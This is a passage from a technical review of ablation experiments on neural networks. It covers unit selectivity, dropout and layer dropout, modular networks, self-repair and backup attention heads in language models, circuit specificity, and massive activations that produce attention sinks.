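where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

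Selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may mislead researchers.

### Small average losses and large losses on single classes

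Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's importance. One of their networks was an AlexNet, an early convolutional design, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

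The two results are arithmetically compatible. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of three classes and doesn't change it on the others, average accuracy over 365 classes falls by $60/365$, or 0.16 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but removing any single unit changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

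Noise can inflate the largest of 365 differences, because Zhou and colleagues had only 200 test images per class. To control for this, they rotated the layer's activation space at random, zeroed one of the new axes, and rotated back. Each removal still deleted one direction, but that direction was a random mixture of units instead of a single unit. These removals harmed the worst-affected class less than removing real units did. Noise and the selection of the worst class affect both conditions equally, so the difference between them comes from the units, which must carry information about particular classes in a more concentrated form than arbitrary directions do.

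Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the class it affected most, although selectivity still did not predict the loss in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also removed units greedily, at each step choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units changed almost nothing. A curve of overall accuracy under random removal would therefore suggest that the network is thoroughly distributed, even though accuracy on a single class falls steeply when the units most important to it are removed first.

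Zhou and colleagues also retrained the network with one change at a time. Batch normalisation in every convolutional layer reduced the damage that removing any single unit did to the class most affected, in line with Morcos and colleagues' findings. Silencing a random half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step reduced this damage far more in that layer, but increased it in the layer before. Information became more distributed in the last layer and more concentrated in the one before, so an ablation curve for the last layer alone would exaggerate how distributed the whole network had become.

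In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) tested whether a network needs such specialised units at all. They used a VGG trained to recognise both faces and objects. Ablating the 20% of filters in its last convolutional layer whose removal most impaired face recognition lowered accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. They then retrained the network with these filters permanently switched off, and it recovered fully. It also recovered when they kept the filters for objects switched off as well.

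Ablation correctly identified the filters that the trained network was using, but only retraining could show that a network of this design can recognise faces without them. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units replaced those filters, so the recovered network may use new specialised units or a more distributed solution.

### Ablation as part of training

Some training methods rehearse the damage. Dropout silences each unit with probability $p$ at every training step. It usually also multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$, so that the next layer receives the right total on average. Stochastic depth does the same to the blocks of a residual network:

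$$y_i = y_{i-1} + \frac{m_i}{1-p_i}\,f_i(y_{i-1}), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p_i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some versions omit the factor $1/(1-p_i)$. The drop rate $p_i$ usually rises from near zero at the first block to a maximum at the last, because later blocks depend on the simple features that early ones extract. LayerDrop randomly drops whole transformer layers. All three methods in effect zero-ablate a new random selection of components at each training step, and the weights adapt to the damage as training proceeds.

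Morcos and colleagues trained networks to classify digits with 10%, 20% and 30% dropout. In networks trained on shuffled labels, accuracy held until the ablated fraction reached about the dropout rate used in training, and started to drop soon after. Networks trained on correct labels were much more robust to ablation beyond that rate, and about equally so at all three rates. Their extra robustness therefore came from having learned real patterns rather than from a higher dropout rate.

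The explanation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* is that a memorising network can withstand dropout by copying each piece of information to a few units, and training does not favour more copies than are needed for this. Like the three full copies above, these copies protect the network well against light damage but poorly against heavy damage.

A small experiment from 2025 suggests that dropout may not protect a network against losing as large a share of its neurons as were dropped in training. Senysh and Bychkov compared versions of a network with twenty hidden neurons on separate chips, trained with and without 50% dropout. When intact, the version without dropout was slightly better, with a squared error of 0.0128 against 0.0142. With five neurons off, its error was 437% higher than when intact, while the dropout network's was 49% higher. With seven off, 35%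 of the total, the dropout network's error was 180% higher, which they judged unacceptable. Their conclusion describes the loss from four to seven failures as 10–30%, which contradicts their measurements. The task was also synthetic, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

They attribute the limit to combinations of failures that the network rarely met in training. But with twenty neurons and 50% dropout, eight or more are off in 87% of training steps, so this explanation can't be right for seven failures. The limit more likely comes from a weaker signal. Standard dropout scales up the outputs of the remaining neurons during training. If this network was trained that way, nothing compensates for neurons that fail afterwards, and losing 35% of each of the two hidden layers leaves only about 42% of the usual signal. Removing neurons from such a network without rescaling the rest therefore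 tests a different kind of damage from the kind it was trained with.

Early evidence showed little benefit from stochastic depth. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained this way and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the downsampling blocks. But the ordinary network was already robust to almost any single deletion, so there was little room for improvement. Korol and colleagues compared the two kinds of training over a much wider range of deletions, using 500 choices of blocks to skip, and found the network trained with stochastic depth far more robust on average. They then skipped its blocks in order, starting with those that did the least harm when removed individually. Skipping 20 of 54 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and skipping 36 lowered it by about ten. They don't report the drop rate used in training, so it is unclear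 at what point the share of skipped blocks exceeded it.

In the largest study so far, Elhoushi and colleagues trained language models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters in more than 2,400 runs, varying which layers they dropped during training and when. Skipping layers in a normally trained model made its loss jump immediately, while the loss of models trained with layer dropout rose gradually. They conclude that the average drop rate in training predicts how robust a model will be.

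The researchers' own comparisons show that the average drop rate isn't enough to predict how well a model copes with missing layers, because each kind of training protected best against the pattern of removal it most resembled. They compared models that had the same average rate but different patterns of drops during training. In some, the drop rate rose with depth, and in others, only every other layer could be dropped. The models with alternating drops coped better when the researchers skipped scattered layers in the middle. When the researchers cut off the final layers and read out the answer early, the models with rising rates did better than ordinary models, but those with alternating drops did not.

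The models with alternating drops tolerated missing layers, even though the answer that could be read early from their streams was no better than before. So a model can tolerate skipped layers without keeping the shared estimate readable throughout.

Training a model with skipped layers can protect it well beyond the drop rate used in training, compared with an ordinary model under the same damage. With a uniform or rising drop rate, even models that had skipped only 10% of their layers on average during training had a lower loss than ordinary models at every layer where the researchers stopped them. But their loss stayed steady only when they were stopped within the last portion of the layers, so they could lose far fewer layers without getting worse.

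In some runs the drop rate declined to zero by the end of training, and these models were still about as robust to an early exit as those trained at a constant rate. They also had a lower loss when intact. At 906 million parameters, with dropout reducing training computation by 20%, their loss was 1.983, compared with 1.998 at a constant rate and 1.953 without dropout. When the reduction was 5%, the declining schedule gave a loss of 1.951, so milder dropout did not measurably raise the loss.

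### Networks that lose a whole module

Networks can also differ in how their parts are connected. Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, built recurrent networks out of 24 subnetworks with 32 units each. They trained only the connections between subnetworks and those to the input and output, and left the weights inside each subnetwork at their random starting values. In one design, a central subnetwork exchanges signals with each of the others, which have no connections among themselves. This design follows global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the mind communicate through a shared space. The task was to classify CIFAR-10 images presented as a long sequence.

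| Links between the 24 subnetworks | Trained parameters | Accuracy when intact |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 293,386 | 53.62% |
| A random half of the pairs | 142,858 | 68.91% |
| A random 5% of the pairs | 24,074 | 34.23% |
| Central subnetwork with each other one | 34,313 | 62.59% |

Ennis and colleagues then removed one subnetwork at a time. The workspace network was generally the most resistant, and more than half of the removals left its accuracy above 50%. However, removing the central subnetwork, an obvious bottleneck in the design, ruined the network's performance.

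This comparison does not isolate the effect of the connection pattern, because the networks also differ in how many parameters were trained, and each started from new random weights. The fully connected network also classified poorly before any damage and had a higher training loss than the workspace network, so it may be fragile because it did not learn the task well.

Comparing classes within one network avoids this problem. When intact, the network with half of the possible links recognised frogs and horses about equally well. Removing almost any subnetwork severely impaired its recognition of frogs, while its recognition of horses survived most removals. Ennis and colleagues call the frog class "fragilely distributed". Many subnetworks contributed to recognising frogs, as in distributed computation, but nearly all of them were necessary, like the ten stages in series above. Both classes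 shared the same subnetworks, links and training, so the connection pattern alone can't explain why one was fragile and the other robust.

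## Removing attention heads from language models

Ennis and colleagues' network failed to recognise frogs when almost any of its subnetworks was missing. By contrast, removing an attention head from a language model often changes the output very little, even when the head clearly does important work. The best-studied example is GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task, which Li and Janson used to compare replacement values.

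### The circuit for naming the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies a task called indirect object identification, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output by path patching. This method replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components, using its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. They first found the heads that write directly to the final scores, then the heads that steer those, and so on, until they had 26 heads in seven groups. The main computation has three steps:

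1. Several early heads detect that a name has already occurred.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name.
3. Three "name movers" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.

Two other groups of heads complicate the effects of ablation. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong. The backup name movers contribute little in the intact model, but they copy the name when the name movers are ablated.

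*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the two groups of heads protect each other, using sentences on which the intact model's margin averages 2.57. The table compares the sum of the losses from zeroing each head alone with the loss from zeroing the whole group.

| Heads zeroed | Single losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
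| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate removals. By the formula given earlier, the interaction between the groups is $1.30-0.28-0.30=+0.72$, which has the sign expected of a component and its spare. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the margin, and the model chooses the right name in 71% of sentences, so the heads are not a complete bottleneck.

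The researchers also measured each group's direct contribution, meaning what its own output adds to the margin through the final matrix.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, which the researchers present as a hand-off from the name movers to the backups. But this increase makes up only 1.11 of the 2.52 lost. The other 133 heads, which the hand-off account leaves out, make up 1.16 by going from lowering the right name's score to raising it. The negative name movers probably supply much of this, since one of them, head 10.7, repeatedly ranks among the eight heads whose direct contribution rises most.

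### The Hydra effect and a measure of self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model prompts to complete with facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its values on 15 other prompts and measured the score of the token the intact model favoured.

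McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than subtracting its direct contribution to the output, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while most other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the favoured token's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. On average, this compensation was only partial. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

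This model was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. A network can therefore compensate for missing parts even if none were removed during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution:

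$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. The same calculation for the margin in GPT-2's name circuit gives $-0.28+2.52=2.24$. Khemais's additive network, where two components only appeared to repair each other, has zero self-repair by this definition because ablating one component changes nothing else in the network.

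Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, over a million tokens of its training data. Ablating many of the heads, especially those in later layers, lowered the correct token's score by less than the head's direct contribution to it. Several other model families showed the same pattern. On average, later components compensated for only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For the same head, they compensated for almost nothing on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that ablation raised the correct token's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this compensation, called self-repair, probably has no single clear explanation.

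Their measure can also be negative, when ablating a useful head makes later components work worse. It sums compensation and breakage, so a value near zero may mean that nothing else changed or that the two cancelled out.

### Repair by rescaling

Some heads in Pythia-1B's last layer also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The only remaining explanation was normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length before the model computes the scores. If ablation changes the factor to $S'$, the score of the right token changes by

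$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. The model then scales up everything that remains, as it does after the removal of a single direction. As an invented example, suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$, so the 2% change in length offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss.

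Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

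Rescaling matters less for the margin, which is usually much smaller than the score. If the remaining margin is 2.3, making every score 2% larger adds less than 0.05 to it. Accuracy doesn't change, because rescaling doesn't affect how the tokens are ranked. A study that plots the right token's score will therefore show more of this kind of repair than one that plots accuracy.

### Conditional co-ablation

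To find the heads that take over, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$, such as the three name movers. Let $z_M$ be the list of scores for all tokens after ablating the set $M$. The effect of removing head $u$ is

$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}} \ \text{ in the intact model,} \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}} \ \text{ without } S$$

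The head's score is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities, so $\mathcal{E}$ is a variance averaged over prompts. It is zero when all the scores move by the same amount, which would leave the predictions unchanged, and it gives the most weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. Even an important head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions.

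A proof shows why the second measurement can be necessary. Suppose the model's output contains the term

$$\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are absent, $a_b$ is the activation of a backup $b$, and $w$ is the pattern of scores that the task requires. Another head, $n$, has the same activation as $b$ but no effect on the output. While $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to either activation is zero. Any ranking based on each head's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must therefore treat the two alike. Once the main heads are gone, $q=0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$, so removing $b$ deletes $w$ while removing $n$ still does nothing.

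The proof covers only those three kinds of information about each head separately. Other information from the intact model can help identify the backups. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name separates the backups from other heads with a score of 0.96 on the measure described earlier, known as AUC. Looking for heads that are active on the same inputs as the name movers gives 0.93.

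### What the growth in effect contains

A head's effect changes after $S$ is removed because of its interactions with the heads in $S$. The earlier formula for two components extends to larger sets. The interaction $I_T$ of a set $T$ is the part of its joint effect that is left after subtracting the interactions of all its smaller subsets, where a single head's interaction is simply its own effect. The joint effect of any set is then the sum of the interactions of all its subsets. For $S=\{s,t\}$, subtracting the effect of $S$ from that of $S\cup\{u\}$ cancels every term without $u$ and leaves

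$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + I_{\{u,s\}} + I_{\{u,t\}} + I_{\{u,s,t\}}$$

The difference between the two measurements therefore contains the interactions of every order between $u$ and the removed set. With the three full copies described earlier, every pairwise interaction is zero and the entire loss is in the last term.

In GPT-2's name circuit, higher-order interactions make little difference. Pairwise interactions alone give an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full score, although they require 567 evaluations instead of 283.

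### How well the method finds the backups

The best ranking that uses only the intact model's activations, gradients or single ablations has an AUC of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are removed gives 0.758, and subtracting each head's effect in the intact model from that effect gives 0.941. The subtraction matters more than how effects are measured, since applying it to the gradient method that scored 0.665 raises the AUC to 0.938.

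Despite an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups rank among the top eight heads, and about six rank among the top twenty. The benchmark also favours this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and measuring what changed.

To address this, the researchers built a second list of five heads, chosen for their attention, copying behaviour and weak direct contributions in the intact model. The method scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444. The gap is partly due to how the list was built, since it includes only heads that contribute little to the intact model's answer.

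To test more strictly whether any comparable damage would reveal the same backup heads, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage done by removing them, and in the resulting change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the method found the backups with an AUC of only about 0.40, no better than chance. Freezing the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, and rescaling explains little of that response.

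The growth in a head's effect does not prove that the head keeps the model working. The researchers therefore removed the name movers and fixed selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond.

| Heads fixed at their intact outputs | Further loss of margin |
|---|---|
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight by growth in effect | 0.90 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 |
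| Top eight by activity on the same inputs as the name movers | 1.97 |

The documented backups' response clearly helps, but its effect of 0.57 is only about a quarter of the total self-repair of 2.24. This figure may understate their role, because other heads can still compensate when the backups can't. The result for random heads is too variable to interpret, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

A larger loss in this test does not mean that a method has found the backups more accurately. The researchers also removed each selected group along with the name movers and compared the output with that of a model missing the documented backups. Removing the heads that were active on the same inputs as the name movers reproduced that output less closely than removing the heads chosen by growth in effect, even though fixing the first group had done more than twice as much damage.

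### Other tasks and models

Backups have been documented only for this circuit, so the evidence from elsewhere is less direct. The researchers repeated the freezing test in GPT-2 small on four groups of heads, including those that continue repeated sequences, using three forms of prompt for each group. In 11 of the 12 cases, growth in effect correlated positively with individual heads' repair. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so growth in effect predicts an individual head's repair poorly.

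They also tested eight other models on induction, using random sequences repeated once. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more, chosen in different ways. The table shows the damage from each choice divided by the damage from removing ten random heads.

| Model | Growth in effect | Single ablation | Next-strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
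| Pythia-410M | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.6 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Ranking heads by growth in effect beats random choice in all eight models, but ranking by single ablation does better in three of them. A gradient ranking that never removes the main heads does slightly better on average, scoring 6.9 compared with 6.7 for growth in effect. Rankings also score higher on this test when removing their chosen heads does more damage, and the researchers' own results on the name task show that damage is a poor guide to whether a head is a backup. The test shows that the method finds heads that matter for induction, but it provides much less evidence about whether those heads take over when others are removed.

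### Backups and counterweights

A later component can reduce the damage without taking over the lost function. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found it in the last MLP layer of several models. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 often offset 10% of a head's direct contribution, but different neurons did so on different text.

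Attention heads can also compensate for the removal of other heads. Copy-suppression heads, such as the negative name mover 10.7, lower the score of a token that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, so they suppress it less when the heads promoting it are missing.

A counterweight of this kind and a true spare can look alike under ablation. This table shows the loss in a hypothetical case where a head adds 1 to the score. A negative loss means the score rises.

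| Other component | Head removed | Other component removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare that takes over fully | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A counterweight that subtracts 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The interaction is positive for both the spare ($1-0-0=1$) and the counterweight ($0.3-0.3-(-0.7)=0.7$). Removing the other component alone tells them apart, because removing a counterweight improves the answer. Conditional co-ablation also separates them, but it finds only spares. When the head is gone, a spare's effect grows from 0 to 1, while a counterweight's effect shrinks from 0.7 to 0, which puts the counterweight near the bottom of the ranking. This could explain why a method that is good at finding the backups accounts for only part of the repair in GPT-2's name circuit.

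Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all self-repair comes from counterweights that were already active before the ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a dose $\lambda$. At 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at −1 it takes its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it takes the midpoint. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

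$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. If a component switched on only after the signal had been lost, its contribution would stay flat until that point and then change.

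In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups' importance also grew almost linearly. Each time the researchers turned the name movers down by another 25%, the loss from ablating a backup rose by about 0.014.

Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, a definition that covers seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit. But a component can have a negative slope either because it opposes the right name less or because it supports it more. The eight documented backups together add 0.57 to the intact margin, so they aren't counterweights in the ordinary sense, since they already support the right name before ablation and support it more afterward.

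### Whether models learn to repair themselves

These results can be explained without a mechanism that training developed to cope with damage. Rescaling follows from the architecture, and counterweights follow from computations that already served a purpose in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is probably higher because they measured a single token's score rather than a margin.

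Rushing and Nanda found that the backups, which look more like a repair mechanism, also move names in other kinds of text when the main name movers are intact. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that it is done. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names. Some heads in GPT-2 Medium also became less active when the researchers fed the heads' own output back to them, which is consistent with the output signaling completion.

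On this account, the model has redundant heads with ordinary functions, and ablation leaves one of those functions unperformed. This is the best explanation so far for the name movers, though it may not apply to other heads. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to compensate for ablated induction heads. But the two larger Pythia models Dong tested could still copy after losing any one head, though not after losing a particular set of three, so redundancy for that kind of task may depend on the model.

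### Flat results for single heads

A computation isn't necessarily distributed just because ablating any one head has little effect. In GPT-2 small, the losses from ablating each of the three name mover heads alone add up to only 0.30, yet the heads' direct contributions account for almost the whole margin of 2.57.

The flat result also doesn't predict what happens when more heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks the first ten removals in Pythia-410M of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As the removals continued, the backups' net contribution rose, while copy suppression fell and had almost disappeared by the tenth. After that, the model can gain little more from reducing copy suppression. If no other source of repair replaces it, each further removal should harm performance more than the early ones did, and the curve should bend downwards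 even though the heads contribute equal amounts.

The two kinds of compensation also depend on different routes through the network. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads, the copy-suppression heads still reduced their suppression, but the backup heads barely responded. Experimenters who cut single connections may therefore find less compensation than those who ablate whole heads.

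Measuring a head's direct contribution as well as its ablation loss resolves part of the uncertainty. If the direct contribution is large and the ablation loss is small, something has compensated, and joint removals and freezing can help identify it. If both are small, the head may be idle, or it may work through other heads that have substitutes of their own. The S-inhibition heads, for example, affect the answer by changing where the name mover heads attend.

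### Necessary for one task or for many

Removing a group of heads can show that the group matters for a task, but it may also matter for many other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two fast approximations to activation patching to find the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each input. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in that 10% for at least half of 1,000 inputs.

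They compared the accuracy after zeroing a circuit with the accuracy after zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Necessity was clearly positive for every task except evaluating logical expressions. By this standard, the circuits for the other tasks included components the models depend on. The standard is harder to apply to the two Gemma models because one of the methods produced circuits that were more than 93% MLP blocks. These circuits probably contain most of the model's 26 blocks, which leaves too few for a properly matched random set.

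Li and Subramani measured specificity, the extra accuracy that a task loses when they ablate its own circuit instead of another task's. It was only 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other. Circuits for unrelated tasks shared many of the same components, mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and only three were attention heads. One of the three mainly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

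Circuits made of individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons did, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical input belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating the name task's neuron circuit, however, left accuracy unchanged. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which attention heads are mostly responsible for moving the name.

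Li and Subramani's conclusions also held when they replaced activations with their means instead of zeros, so the lack of specificity isn't only due to damage from zeroing. Even removing the components that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's usually harmed other tasks as much as the task they came from. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

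## Searches for the few neurons and weights whose removal destroys a language model

The circuits that Li and Subramani compared shared many components, so some parts of a language model seem to matter for almost everything it does. Other researchers have searched directly for the smallest set of neurons or weights whose removal stops a model from producing readable text. In several models, zeroing a single weight or a few activations is enough. These collapses initially appear to be the clearest evidence of a bottleneck in any language model.

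### Massive activations

In the residual streams of many language models, a few values are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates per token, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a middle layer, with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four are massive, and the largest is about 2,600. The massive values always lie in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

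Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The accuracy figures are averages over five multiple-choice tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
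| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would average about 40% on these tests, so both models did no better than chance after zeroing. The infinite perplexity is less informative than it looks, because it can result from a single correct token whose probability is too small for the computer to represent. LLaMA2-13B's perplexity of 5,729 is well below the 32,000 that a uniform guess over its vocabulary would give, so by this measure the collapsed model still did better than uniform guessing.

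As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, which had no effect. This control is weak because it changes each value by about 0.2 instead of by hundreds or thousands. The last row of the table is much stronger evidence, because the model worked as well as before with means that came from 100 other texts and so contained no information about the current one.

LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on these four activations without getting any usable information from them. If they were an information bottleneck, setting them to their mean would also have done serious damage. Similarly, replacing 273.15 with zero in a program that converts Celsius to kelvin makes every answer wrong, although that constant contains no information about the temperature. In Li and Janson's terms, zeroing the activations does harm by spoofing rather than deletion.

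### From a massive activation to an attention sink

The constant matters mainly because of how attention works. A head's weights over the positions it can attend to must add up to 1, even when none of those positions holds useful information. In most trained transformers, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer.

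Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a different group from the one that named massive activations, traced how they lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The MLP block of an early layer creates the massive values. For each affected coordinate $k$, its output is roughly $\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ a very large number. The output is enormous when $h$ points along $s$ and negligible otherwise. All affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.
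2. The first token can attend only to itself. Its attention block therefore applies the same linear map on every prompt, and this map turns the token's vector towards $s$. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, with a similar result.
3. The residual stream carries the massive values forward. Later blocks add values hundreds of times smaller, until one or a few blocks near the end add the opposite values and cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of the second layer creates them and that of the 31st cancels them.
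4. Each block in between normalises the stream before reading it. In a token with massive activations, normalisation shrinks every other coordinate to almost nothing, so all such tokens look nearly identical to the attention heads. Many heads have learned to give this fixed pattern a high score.

The order of events is similar in Qwen3-4B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations begin in layer 7 and attention sinks begin in layer 8.

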